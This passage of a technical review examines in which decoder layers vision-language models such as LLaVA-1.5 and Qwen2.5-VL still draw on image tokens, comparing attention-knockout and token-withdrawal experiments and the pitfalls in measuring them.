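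Even in the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, the results still differ somewhat. Kaduri and colleagues attribute most of the transfer to layers 4 to 20, while Neo and colleagues find the largest effect in layers 15 to 24. The F1 score used by Kaduri and colleagues reflects the whole transfer from image to text, including what the prompt positions take in early, whereas Neo and colleagues measured only one object's direct link to the last position. It makes sense for that link to matter later, since the last position needs information about the question before it can attend to the right object. In a separate attention analysis of the same model, Kaduri and colleagues also used layers 16 to 24 to find the image regions that generated words attend to when they name small objects.

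The studies conflict more seriously over the last prompt position. Zhang and colleagues found almost no direct transfer to it from the image tokens, whereas Neo and colleagues found a moderate amount. Differences in the questions probably explain much of this. "Wood or metal?" contains the answer, so the model can mark the right option without retrieving a word from the image. To answer "What is on the bed?", the model has to produce the word "cat", which isn't in the question, at the end of the prompt. Kim and colleagues also used a naming task, and their model read almost all the image information it needed at three positions at the end of the prompt.

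Zhang and colleagues' one partial exception fits this explanation. The question "In which part of the image is the dog?" names the dog but not the answer, and they saw a slight direct transfer for questions of this type. The explanation is incomplete, though, because their comparison questions don't offer a list of answers either, and they saw nothing similar for those.

The results for the early layers are harder to reconcile. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking a window around layers 0 to 4 lowered the probability of the answer by 60%. Yet InternVL2-76B described photographs almost as well as usual without access to the image tokens in its first 20 layers. Differences between the models may explain this, since the early drop was much smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B than in the 13B model. The measures also differ. A word whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.38 may still be the model's most likely output,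 in which case a list of objects would not show the drop.

Findings of this kind can also vary between families of language models. Geva and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and GPT-J, the early feed-forward layers contribute most to the facts that the model builds up at the subject of a sentence. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, the early attention layers contribute more. Although this result is about text, it is a reason to repeat the experiments on a Qwen-based image model before applying LLaVA's layer numbers to it.

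The studies disagree little about the late layers. Zhang and colleagues report effects in the early and middle layers, and Kaduri and colleagues found almost none after the halfway point. Only Neo and colleagues measured a clear loss in a late window, which begins just before the last third of the decoder.

### Other layers and positions can take over

A model can take a lot from the image even if blocking any single window has only a small effect. Suppose the last prompt position can read the colour of a car at either layer 12 or layer 26 of 32, and one reading is enough. A nine-layer window can't cover both layers, so no window changes the answer. Cumulative blocking from layer 10 removes the colour completely, but cumulative blocking from layer 20 has no effect because the model has already read the colour at layer 12.

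For questions that offer a choice of two attributes, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of adjacent layers blocked at once in LLaVA-1.5-13B from one to 15. Blocking the last prompt position from attending to the question lowered the probability of the answer by at most about 2% with one layer and by about 60% with 15. Fifteen independent losses of 2% would compound to only 26%, so either the layers partly replace one another or the answer's probability starts so high that small losses of information barely lower it. In Neo and colleagues' table, blocking all layers likewise did more damage than blocking any one window of layers.

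Windows are also less sensitive at the end of the decoder, where they are cut short. In a 40-layer decoder, a nine-layer window centred on layer 40 contains only five layers. Since wider windows have larger effects, a curve of windowed results will tend to flatten towards the end even if the late layers matter as much as the ones before them.

Information can also travel indirectly through other positions, such as the question words. If a researcher hides only some image tokens, the remaining ones may already carry their content. In an experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) blocked selected image tokens instead of pruning them, so the text could not attend to them but other image tokens could. Performance hardly changed when the blocked tokens had low attention to the text, but it fell considerably when they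 had high attention. The small loss for low-attention tokens could mean that they contained nothing useful, or that later image tokens passed their information on.

Information can bypass an attention block even within a single position, because a position keeps its running state whether or not it attends to itself. Zhang and colleagues blocked the last prompt position from attending to itself, found almost no change, and concluded that the position's own input contains no crucial information, but their test could not have removed that information.

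Cumulative blocking blocks all these indirect routes if it hides every image token from every text position, including the generated ones. The researcher can start by blocking only the last layer, then move the first blocked layer, l, earlier until the answer gets worse. If nothing changes with l = 22 of 32, the model does not need the image tokens in the last 11 layers for that question. For a claim about one object, the mask should cover the object and at least a border around it, as Neo and colleagues' did, and the researcher should report the result of blocking all layers as a baseline for the windows of layers.

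A model may still read image tokens in layers where it doesn't need them. In the car example, the model reads the colour at layer 26 in a normal run, but cumulative blocking from layer 20 misses this because the reading is redundant. To find such redundant readings, a researcher can adapt the design in which Kaduri and colleagues left attention open only in layers 20 to 40, and leave it open only in the late layers. If the model then recovers the colour, its late layers can read it from the image tokens, even though the model doesn't normally need them to.

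### Masking can do damage of its own

The score may drop only because attention knockout creates attention patterns that never occurred in training, rather than because the model lost image information.

One source of disturbance is easy to calculate. If a head gives a share A of its attention to the blocked tokens, the mask turns every other weight α into

α′ = α / (1 − A)

Liu and Wu found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image tokens receive an average of 68% of the attention in the first layer and 4% in the later layers. Blocking these tokens in a head that gives them 68% makes the other weights about three times as large, so the system prompt and the question contribute about three times as strongly to the update. In a head that gives them 4%, the other weights grow by only 4%. Early blocking is therefore likely to disturb the model much more than late blocking, though individual heads can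 be exceptions. One head in the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-13B gave the image 80% of its attention, so the mask would multiply its remaining weights by five.

The disturbance caused by masking itself may account for part of the large early drops, both Zhang and colleagues' 60% and the 12% that Neo and colleagues' model lost when the last position could not see the background in layers 1 to 10. There is less reason to doubt the results for late layers. Such disturbance will usually make answers worse, so it can make a model seem to depend on image tokens when it doesn't, but it will rarely hide real dependence. Unfamiliar attention patterns are therefore not a good reason to distrust a result where late blocking has no effect, as in InternVL2-76B.

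Neo and colleagues' table contains a good control for the late losses. In layers 15 to 24, hiding the object and a one-token border reduced the share of correct answers to 0.82, while hiding every other image token, usually a far larger number, reduced it only to 0.96. In layers 21 to 31, the figures were 0.89 and 0.98. If the mask caused these losses by upsetting the attention weights, the larger mask should have caused the larger loss. The losses from hiding the object are therefore probably due to missing information about the object.

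Another control is to hide the same number of image tokens chosen at random. When Neo and colleagues replaced 40 random image tokens with average tokens, the model lost none of its correct answers to the 100 questions, but it lost 87% of them when they replaced the tokens for the object and its border. A researcher could also apply the mask to questions that don't require the image, such as "What is the capital of France?" If those answers also get worse, the mask is damaging something other than the model's access to the image.

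Another option is to substitute average keys and values instead of masking, as Kim and colleagues did. Average vectors may also be unlike those the model normally processes, but the attention weights do not have to shift as abruptly. If both methods produce similar losses, the result is much more convincing than with either one alone.

### Easy questions hide small effects

Zhang and colleagues chose question types on which the models did well. They used three of the four types of GQA questions with two options, on which LLaVA-1.5-13B scored between 87% and 97%. They left out open questions about relations between objects (53%) and about what kind of thing an object is (63%). Then they kept only correctly answered questions. This selection makes sense for tracing how a model arrives at an answer, but the remaining questions are poorly suited to detecting a small contribution from the late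 layers.

The reason is that the probability of a confident answer barely moves. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and m is the difference between their scores before the model converts them into probabilities. The probability of the right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Suppose that attention to image tokens in late layers adds 2 to m for both an easy question and a close decision. For the easy question, with m = 6, blocking this attention lowers p from 0.998 to 0.982, a change of −1.6% that would be hard to see on a plot. For the close decision, with m = 0.5, the same block lowers p from 0.62 to 0.18, a change of −71%, and the model gives the wrong answer.

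Researchers can deal with this by reporting the changes in both m and probability, and by including questions on which the model is nearly undecided. When the model is confident, counting correct answers is even less sensitive than measuring probabilities, because the count changes only when an answer flips.

Keeping only correct answers also has the opposite effect of making a mask look more harmful, because accuracy starts at 100% and can only fall. Even a mask that changed answers at random would appear to do harm, whereas in an unselected sample some wrong answers would become right and partly cancel the loss. Masking the same number of random image tokens for comparison shows how much of the decline comes from this selection.

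The model may also be able to answer without using the image. If the question is whether a door is wood or metal, a guess is right half the time, and knowing that most doors are wooden improves the odds. Answers to such questions will depend little on the image tokens in any layer. In one experiment, Neo and colleagues guarded against this by covering the object with noise and keeping only the images for which the model then failed to identify it. That left 4,318 images where the answer depended on seeing the object.

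Finally, all three studies report mostly averages. An average change of −5% could mean that every question depends slightly on the blocked layers, or that one question in 20 depends on them completely and the other 19 not at all. These cases have very different implications for removing image tokens to save time, and distinguishing them requires results for individual questions.

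## Removing all image tokens after a chosen layer

Researchers can remove all image tokens after a chosen layer instead of blocking attention to them. They mostly do this to make the model faster, but the results also help show whether text positions need to attend to image tokens in the late layers.

### Why withdrawal is equivalent to blocking

Suppose all image tokens leave the sequence after layer l. In layer l+1, text position i computes its attention weight for position j as

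α(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ over accessible positions k of exp(s(i, k))

where s is the attention score. Cumulative blocking sets the scores for image tokens to minus infinity, which makes their terms in the sum zero. Withdrawal leaves those terms out of the sum. Either way, the weights for the text positions are the same, and so is the attention update. The feed-forward update uses only a position's own state, so the text positions enter layer l+2 in identical states, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. In the blocked run, the model keeps updating the image tokens, but no text position reads the result.

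Removing all image tokens after layer l is the same test as blocking every text position, including those of generated words, from attending to any image token from layer l+1 onwards.

Deleting the image tokens is equivalent to blocking attention to them only if the remaining tokens keep their position numbers. LLaVA's language model rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 35 system-prompt tokens and 576 image tokens, the first question token is number 612. If the model renumbers the sequence after the deletion, that token becomes number 36, and its distance from the end of the system prompt shrinks from 577 to 1. This changes attention between text positions, which blocking would not do.

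*Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference* compared the two options in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Renumbering lowered the score from 85.96 to 85.41 on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in the picture, and from 36.30 to 35.90 on MMMU, a set of college-level questions. These differences are small, but as large as some of the effects researchers want to measure with withdrawal.

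Pruning only some of the image tokens, as FastV does, is a weaker test than removing them all. If the score stays the same, the text positions may still be getting information from the tokens that remain.

### How visual token withdrawal chooses a layer

Visual token withdrawal (VTW) and a pruning method called PyramidDrop both date from 2024. Their main tests used older models, from the LLaVA-1.5 generation, but later researchers have largely followed the same experimental design.

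VTW chooses the withdrawal layer separately for each model and dataset. It takes 20 random examples from the dataset and runs the full model on them. It then repeats the run with the image tokens withdrawn at layer 5, at layer 6 and so on, and each time compares the two output distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ over words w of p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

Here p(w) is the probability that the full model gives to word w, and q(w) is the probability after the image tokens are removed. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. The search stops at the first layer where the divergence falls below 0.003. With only two possible answers, a drop in the preferred answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.875 gives a divergence of about 0.003.

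This limit is strict for a single question but less strict for the average over a sample. If the probability of the model's preferred answer to one of the 20 questions fell from 0.55 to 0.45, the model would change its answer, but that question's divergence would be 0.02. Averaging it with 19 unchanged questions gives 0.001, well below the threshold. The sample can also miss rare kinds of question. If 5% of a dataset's questions require reading small print, a random sample of 20 will contain none of them about 36% of the time.

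On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the rule selected layer 15 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and accuracy was 69.70%, compared with 69.61% for the full model. With a looser threshold of 0.006, it selected layer 12, and accuracy was 69.01%. In the main experiments, the researchers set the layer by hand so that VTW would need less computation than FastV, the earlier pruning method. They used layer 16 for the 7B model and layer 20 of 40 for the 13B model. The main experiments therefore show the effect of removing image tokens halfway through the decoder, but they do not test the selection rule.

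The layer numbers are also slightly ambiguous. In the published formula, the image tokens are removed before layer K, so they would be present for K − 1 layers. But the researchers report that K = 16 saves exactly half of the image-token computation in a 32-layer model, so the tokens were probably present for 16 layers.

### Results from LLaVA-1.5-7B

The table shows VTW's results on six benchmarks: ScienceQA, MMMU, POPE, AI2D (questions about diagrams), MMBench (multiple-choice questions on many visual skills) and the 14 subtasks of MME. The last row shows the results when the researchers withdrew the image tokens at a random layer between 8 and 24.

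| Image tokens | AI2D | ScienceQA | MMMU | MMBench | POPE | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present in all 32 layers | 55.21 | 69.61 | 35.60 | 64.09 | 85.83 | 1,866.10 |
| Withdrawn at layer 16 | 55.44 | 69.66 | 36.30 | 64.00 | 85.96 | 1,872.43 |
| Withdrawn at a random layer, 8 to 24 | 55.36 | 69.21 | 36.10 | 55.61 | 76.05 | 1,741.34 |

Removing the image tokens at layer 16 hardly changes any of the scores. The last row shows which benchmarks could have revealed a loss. Removing the tokens at a random layer, sometimes a very early one, lowered scores by about 8 points on MMBench and 10 on POPE, but AI2D and MMMU scores rose slightly. Either the text positions already held the image information needed for those two benchmarks by about layer 8, or the model's score on them depends little on the image. In either case, a nearly unchanged score at layer 16 is weak evidence of how the model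 handles questions that require closer inspection of the image.

The researchers also applied VTW to LISA, a system that outlines objects in a picture, and LISA's scores did not change. They present this as evidence that withdrawal preserves fine-grained abilities. But LISA draws the outlines with a separate segmentation network that also receives the image, so the language model only has to indicate which object to outline.

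In *PyramidDrop*, Xing, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a more demanding test, the text-reading benchmark TextVQA. They deleted different shares of the image tokens at layers 2, 8, 16 and 24 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping the tokens that received the most attention from the text. At layer 2, every deletion lowered the score. At layer 16, keeping only 10% of the image tokens, about 58, caused no obvious decline. At layer 24, the score barely depended on how many tokens remained.

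The layer-16 result doesn't show that text positions have stopped taking information from the image tokens, because the 58 remaining tokens were those the text attended to most and may well have contained the relevant writing. The method that Xing and colleagues built on this result also never removes all the image tokens. It halves their number three times, from 576 to 288, 144 and finally 72, which remain through the last quarter of the decoder. With this schedule, the TextVQA score fell from 58.2 to 57.6 and the GQA score from 62.0 to 60.1.

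In the standard LLaVA evaluation on TextVQA, the prompt includes a list of words that a separate text-recognition program found in the photograph. The model can sometimes copy the answer from this list, which remains available after the image tokens are removed. Xing and colleagues probably used the same prompts, because their full model's score of 58.2 matches the published LLaVA result. If so, their flat curve is weaker evidence about reading text from the image than it would be without the list.

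Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Mini*, deleted all the image tokens in groups of four layers, from layers 1–4 to layers 29–32, and tested LLaVA-1.5 on GQA and MMBench. Deletion in the early layers destroyed the model's visual understanding, while deletion in the later layers had little effect. Their wording suggests that the tokens were missing only from the chosen four layers, which would be weaker evidence than deleting them from every layer after a chosen point.

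The size of the early loss raises doubts about this interpretation, though. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) blocked attention from text to image in layers 1 to 7 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the GQA score fell only from 61.95 to 57.18. A total loss after deletion in layers 1 to 4 would make more sense if the tokens had stayed out of all the later layers as well. If they did, the experiment removed the tokens from a chosen layer onward, and the small effect in the late layers is stronger evidence that those layers make little use of image tokens.

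LLaVA-Mini goes further by passing only one compressed image token into the decoder. Before the decoder starts, a newly trained module lets the question's tokens attend to all the image tokens. The researchers report that this model performs about as well as LLaVA-1.5 on 11 image benchmarks. Text positions can evidently carry most of the information that these benchmarks require, at least when the model is trained to use them this way. This result doesn't show how LLaVA-1.5 itself distributes that information.

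### When text positions stop needing the image

Fan and colleagues looked for the layer after which LLaVA-1.5-7B no longer needs image tokens for GQA. Discarding all of them from layer 20 of 32 onwards lowered the score from 61.95 to 59.13. Discarding them from layer 26 lowered it only to 61.91, a drop of about five questions in 12,000.

The result at layer 20 qualifies VTW's claim. VTW removed the image tokens from the same model four layers earlier and found no loss, but did not test on GQA. On GQA, the model still gets useful information from the image tokens between layers 20 and 25, a range that extends into the last third of the decoder. Removing image tokens at a layer that is safe for six benchmarks may therefore reduce performance on a seventh, even one that consists mostly of short questions about ordinary photographs.

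Fan and colleagues also blocked attention from text to image in different ranges of layers. Layers 27 to 32 are the last in the decoder, so blocking attention there is equivalent to removing the image tokens after layer 26.

| Layers blocked | GQA | MME, perception part | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 1,507.6 | 58.2 |
| 1–7 | 61.5 | 1,411.2 | 56.8 |
| 9–15 | 51.7 | 722.6 | 51.1 |
| 27–32 | 61.8 | 1,488.5 | 58.1 |

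The GQA score of 61.5 in the row for layers 1 to 7 matches the run that used attention merging, not the plain blocking run, whose reported score is 57.18. Attention merging adds up all the attention that a text position gives to the 576 image tokens and redirects it to one of them. The total attention to the image stays the same, but the text can no longer read the other 575 tokens.

Attention merging separates the effect of losing image information from the effect of disturbing the attention weights. In layers 1 and 2, plain blocking lowered the GQA score from 61.95 to 57.41, but merging left it at 61.98, so the harm there probably came from disturbing the attention weights. In layers 9 to 15, the score was slightly lower with merging (49.42) than with blocking (51.73), so the text positions there depend on the content of the image tokens. Disturbed attention weights may also partly explain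 why one attention knockout study found a large effect in the first few layers and another found almost none.

Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HiDrop*, measured how LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance depends on the layer at which all image tokens are removed. Performance collapsed when they were removed in the shallow or middle layers, but there was almost no loss beyond layer 24. Performance was slightly below the full model's with removal at layer 25 and equal to it at layer 26. This agrees closely with Fan and colleagues' results but does not independently confirm them, because the two studies come from the same research group and share several authors.

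Wu and colleagues then trained new versions of the model in which the image tokens enter the decoder at layer 9 and leave at a chosen layer. For every exit layer from 22 to 28, these versions averaged between 98.4% and 100% of the original model's performance across 11 benchmarks. The best exit layer was 26, with 100%, while layer 27 gave 98.6%. Keeping image tokens for one more layer is unlikely to do that much harm, so differences of this size probably reflect chance variation between training runs. The experiment shows that a model can learn to work without image tokens after layer 22, but not that the original LLaVA-1.5-7B can do so without this training.

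The layer after which image tokens can be removed also varies between questions. Fan and colleagues' pruning method first reduces the image tokens to about ten, then removes the remaining ones once they have had no measurable influence on the last prompt position for two consecutive layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it removed them at layer 23.9 on average. Using the same removal layer for a whole benchmark will be later than necessary for some questions and may be too early for others.

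### Comparing the loss with a no-image baseline

Claims of "little loss" usually compare the score after removing the image tokens with the full score. This can be misleading because part of the full score may not depend on the image. If a model scores 60% with the image and 58% without it, removing the tokens after any layer can lower the score by at most about two points.

A better measure is the share of the image's contribution that survives:

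retained visual benefit = (score after removal − score with no image) / (full score − score with no image)

It is 1 if withdrawal costs nothing and 0 if the model does no better than it would without the image.

VTW's experiments on MME provide all the numbers for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model scored 1,866.10 normally, 970.89 without an image, and 1,872.43 when the image tokens were present only in layers 1 to 16. The retained visual benefit is therefore

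(1,872.43 − 970.89) / (1,866.10 − 970.89) = 901.54 / 895.21 = 1.007

or about 101%. The image adds almost 900 points to the score, and the model keeps all of them without image tokens in the second half of the decoder. For MME as a whole, the claim of little loss is correct.

The calculation matters more for removing the image tokens at a random layer. The score of 1,741.34 is 93% of the full score, but the model retains only 86% of the visual benefit. It has therefore lost about 14% of what the image contributed, twice the 7% drop in the raw score.

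The model scored 970.89 points without an image, which is less than random guessing should give. MME has two questions about each picture, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The score for a subtask is the percentage of correct answers plus the percentage of pictures for which both answers are correct. Random guessing should therefore give 50 + 25 = 75 points per subtask, or 1,050 over all 14. The researchers interpret the model's score as a sign that it can answer some questions from the text alone. It may be able to, but a total below the expected score for guessing is not evidence of that.

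The researchers also gave the model a plain white image and removed its tokens after layer 16. The score fell to 845.39, about 1,027 points lower than with the real image when its tokens were removed at the same layer. Since the text positions had no access to either image after layer 16, the whole difference must come from image information that had reached them by then. This is direct evidence that most of the information MME requires has moved into the text positions by the middle of the decoder. The white image probably also made the model answer "no" more often, since the score is not far above the 700 that a model would get by always giving the same answer.

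Even a retained visual benefit of 101% can hide the loss of a whole ability. The full model scored 140 on the MME subtask for reading text. If withdrawal had reduced this to 75, the level of guessing, and left the other 13 subtasks unchanged, the retained visual benefit for the total would still have been 93%. The model actually scored 137.5 on this subtask after withdrawal, but researchers could not have ruled out such a loss from the total alone. They should therefore calculate the measure for each type of question, with a separate no-image score for each.

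The measure becomes unreliable when the image adds little to the score. On MMMU, the full model scored 35.60, and its score rose to 36.30 after withdrawal. If it scored 33 without the image, the image would contribute only 2.6 points, and the retained visual benefit would be 127%, which would mostly be noise. VTW's no-image baseline covers only MME, so its flat results on the other five benchmarks are harder to interpret.

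### Benchmarks that require only a rough view of the image

Scores on a benchmark can depend on the image yet change little when detail is lost. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven open models on POPE, MME and A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that combine pictures with general knowledge. They removed the image, blacked out parts of it, added noise, or hid the object being asked about.

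Without the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.50 on POPE and from 0.80 to 0.50 on MME, the level of guessing. On A-OKVQA it fell from 0.77 to 0.38. Guessing would give 0.25 there because each question has four options, although Lan and colleagues describe all these results as near chance. The strongest model without an image, Qwen3-VL-32B, reached 0.51. A model's A-OKVQA score can therefore look good after its image tokens are removed partly because it can answer some of the questions without the image.

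When Lan and colleagues blacked out three quarters of the image area, LLaVA-1.5-7B still scored 0.76 on POPE, 0.69 on MME and 0.65 on A-OKVQA. The formula gives a retained visual benefit of 59%, 63% and 69% for these scores. Deleting a random 75% of the image tokens before the decoder lowered the model's POPE accuracy by only about 3%.

Hiding the object had surprisingly little effect. On POPE questions about objects that were in the picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" 97% of the time with the original image, 87% after the researchers blacked out the object's exact pixels, and 71% after they covered a whole box around it. The black silhouette may have revealed the object, but the box removed that clue. The model seems to infer many answers from the surroundings, as when a baseball field suggests a glove.

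This limits what VTW's POPE result can show. The score of 85.96 after withdrawal means that by layer 16 the text positions contain enough information to judge whether an object is likely to be in the scene. They could contain that information without encoding the object's colour, its exact position or the writing on it.

Lan and colleagues also measured the decision margin between "yes" and "no". Hiding or replacing the object consistently reduced this margin, often without changing the answer. Removing the image tokens could similarly reduce the margin without lowering accuracy.

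### What a flat withdrawal curve proves

Suppose a researcher removes all image tokens from layer 26 onwards, and the model's score stays the same on a benchmark that clearly depends on the image. Then the text positions don't need to read image tokens in those layers to reach that score, so the model doesn't need the late updates to the image tokens either.

A flat curve shows that the model can do without the late image tokens, but they may still contain information, and text positions may still use them in a normal run. A pair of results from Fan and colleagues suggests that text positions do use them. The model scored 61.91 on GQA when the researchers discarded the image tokens from layer 26 to the end, and 61.40 when they skipped image processing only in layer 26 and let it continue afterwards. The two runs differ only in whether the text positions had access to image tokens in layers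 27 to 32. The scores differ by about 60 questions in 12,000, so that access must have changed some of the answers.

In this case, late access to the image made the answers worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that image information adds noise by this stage. It's also possible that skipping one layer leaves the image tokens in a state that later layers don't normally receive. Either way, text positions took information from the image tokens in the last six layers, although the withdrawal curve is flat there.

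The average score can stay the same while individual answers change. VTW's total on MME rose by 6.33 points after withdrawal at layer 16. Five subtasks, including counting and commonsense reasoning, gained about 26 points in total, while five others, including code and arithmetic, lost 20. (The published score for the scene subtask doesn't fit the total and seems to repeat the score next to it, so this calculation uses the value implied by the total.) Some subtasks have only 40 questions, so a few changed answers could explain most of these differences.

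Fan and colleagues counted such changes on GQA. Their fully pruned model, which also removes image tokens in earlier layers, gave a different answer from the original model on 1,125 of about 12,000 questions. It corrected 234 wrong answers and lost 325 correct ones, so the score fell by only about 0.8 points although 9% of the answers changed. Many of the changes were only in wording, such as "computer" instead of "monitor". The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing all image tokens after a late layer, which would presumably change fewer answers.

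Counting gains and losses separately also helps distinguish a real decline from chance. If each of the 559 changes between right and wrong had been equally likely to go either way, the difference between gains and losses would typically be about √559, or 24. The actual difference was 91, so the pruned model is almost certainly worse, even though its score fell by only 0.8 points. A researcher who removes image tokens at layer 26 could report the same two counts, along with the change in decision margin for each question, to show whether a flat curve means that almost nothing changed or that gains and losses cancelled out.

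## How the result changes with the task and the model

Most of the evidence so far comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B and from questions about ordinary photographs. Other tasks and models can need image tokens in much later layers. Without image tokens in the second half of its decoder, LLaVA-1.5-7B can still judge whether an object is in a picture, but it can hardly read a sign. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 28-layer model from Alibaba released in 2025, still takes text from the image in its last few layers.

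### The same removal layer in four models

Luo and colleagues withdrew all image tokens at layer 16 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and three other models. Layer 16 is the setting that visual token withdrawal (VTW) uses for LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA-NeXT is another name for LLaVA-1.6, the version that accepts larger images. The ten benchmarks include OCRBench, which tests how well a model reads text in images, and VizWiz, which consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Each cell shows the full model's score and the score after withdrawal.

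| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the decoder | 32 | 32 | 28 | 36 |
| Relative depth of layer 16 | 50% | 50% | 57% | 44% |
| POPE | 85.9 → 86.9 | 87.6 → 87.4 | 87.6 → 70.6 | 89.1 → 73.9 |
| ScienceQA | 69.5 → 69.7 | 70.2 → 70.0 | 87.5 → 80.3 | 94.4 → 81.1 |
| MMMU | 36.1 → 35.7 | 36.0 → 35.6 | 50.0 → 43.6 | 51.3 → 47.3 |
| MMBench | 64.2 → 63.9 | 67.1 → 66.8 | 83.3 → 68.2 | 84.8 → 67.5 |
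| MME | 1,866 → 1,852 | 1,851 → 1,853 | 2,516 → 1,659 | 2,390 → 1,808 |
| AI2D | 55.2 → 55.4 | 65.4 → 65.4 | 82.4 → 63.1 | 83.8 → 69.9 |
| GQA | 61.9 → 54.8 | 64.3 → 55.4 | 60.4 → 46.0 | 61.6 → 43.7 |
| VizWiz | 54.1 → 49.7 | 60.8 → 54.9 | 70.8 → 52.9 | 69.4 → 54.8 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 → 52.2 | 61.4 → 47.7 | 77.8 → 65.4 | 80.1 → 51.2 |
| OCRBench | 31.5 → 5.2 | 52.2 → 6.9 | 84.1 → 42.4 | 82.8 → 37.0 |
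| Average share of the score kept | 88.6% | 86.5% | 76.9% | 75.8% |

OCRBench accounts for most of the loss in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Excluding it raises the average share of the score that the model keeps from 88.6% to 96.6%. Six of the other nine scores hardly change. This agrees with the results in the VTW paper, although that paper did not test GQA, VizWiz or OCRBench. The two Qwen models score lower on every benchmark, and excluding OCRBench raises their averages only to about 80%.

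The position of layer 16 doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses more than LLaVA-1.5-7B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept its image tokens for 57% of its layers and LLaVA for 50%, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B should have lost less. The comparison is less fair to Qwen3-VL-8B, which kept its image tokens for only 44% of its layers. These percentages are approximate because Luo and colleagues do not define the layer setting further, and the computation they report for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 50% of the full model's, is lower than keeping image tokens for 16 of 28 layers should give.

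Higher starting scores also do not fully explain why the Qwen models lose more. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B start within two points of each other, but LLaVA's score rises by one point and Qwen's falls by 17. At layer 16, Qwen's text positions often do not yet contain enough information to determine whether an object, such as a dog, is in the picture.

LLaVA-NeXT-7B produces more image tokens than LLaVA-1.5-7B and reads text much better, but the pattern of its losses is nearly the same. Having more image tokens is therefore not enough to make a model depend on them into later layers when the question is about objects. The language model or its training probably matters more.

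### Measuring one image token at a time

*When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "information horizon" for the layer after which removing all image tokens does not reduce a model's performance. It also proposed a way to measure how much each image token contributes at each layer.

To measure image token k at layer l, they run the model up to layer l, delete every image token except k, and record the probability of the first token of the correct answer. Then they delete k as well and record the probability again:

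information(k, l) = p(correct, only image token k left) − p(correct, no image token left)

If the correct answer is "red" and its probability is 0.40 with one token on the car door and 0.30 with none, that token has a score of 0.10 at that layer.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these scores differ widely between image tokens in layers 1 to 7. In a photograph of a baseball game, the tokens on the player score high and those on the grass score low. The differences begin to shrink around layer 9, and by layer 16 of 32 all the scores are close to zero.

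This pattern may explain why methods for choosing which image tokens to keep do no better than random deletion in later layers. If no image token contributes anything, it makes no difference which ones the model keeps. Wu and colleagues tested several of these methods, including FastV. When they deleted 90% of the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B at one of layers 16 to 20, none of the methods beat random deletion. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 87.5% deleted, random deletion caught up with the methods at about layer 21 of 28 on MME and layer 24 on TextVQA.

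But random deletion would also do well if the image tokens still mattered and were interchangeable. Another experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that this is the case for text reading in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used DivPrune, which keeps a varied set of image tokens, to delete about half of them before the decoder. Then they either deleted all the remaining image tokens at layer 26 of 28, or kept a random selection of them, a quarter of the original number, from layer 25 onwards.

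| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | TextVQA | DocVQA | OCRBench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 85.4 | 94.9 | 88.5 | 79.8 |
| DivPrune only | 83.1 | 92.7 | 84.1 | 79.4 |
| DivPrune, then no image tokens from layer 26 | 75.8 | 89.8 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
| DivPrune, then a random quarter from layer 25 | 82.8 | 92.9 | 83.3 | 79.9 |

On the three benchmarks that require reading, including DocVQA (questions about scanned documents), removing all the image tokens lowers scores by 3 to 7 points, but keeping a random quarter of them prevents almost all of that loss. So text positions do take information from image tokens in the last two or three layers of this model, although it hardly matters which image tokens are kept. On MMBench, removing the image tokens from these layers makes no clear difference.

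### How far to trust the single-token measure

Image tokens can matter together even when each one has a score near zero. Suppose the question is whether two cups have the same colour. The probability of the right answer is 0.50 with no image tokens, still 0.50 with one token on either cup, and 0.95 with one token on each cup. Both tokens get a score of zero, although deleting them together lowers the probability by 0.45. The same could happen when a word stretches over several patches and no single patch is enough to identify it.

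Redundancy distorts the scores in the other direction. If each of 100 tokens on a red car can alone raise the probability of "red" from 0.30 to 0.90, their scores add up to 60, although together they can raise it by at most 0.70. Wu and colleagues compared pruning methods by adding up the scores of the image tokens each method kept. Those totals can rank the methods roughly, but they do not measure how much of the image information each method keeps.

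The problem of information held jointly by several tokens is probably worst for crowded pictures. In *Seeing Beyond Redundancy*, Hannan, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made images with between one and 200 simple shapes and measured how widely activity in Molmo, another open model, was spread over the image tokens. Pictures with more shapes took more tokens to represent. The study didn't show which activations the model uses, but its result is a reason to be careful with a measure that leaves only one image token in place.

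Wu and colleagues also tried the reverse measure, which deletes one image token and keeps all the others. This measure is weaker when image tokens are redundant, because a neighbouring patch can make up for the missing one. They found that the original measure was at least as good for choosing which tokens to keep at layer 3 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. That comparison is weak evidence about late layers, and it doesn't test for information that several tokens hold jointly.

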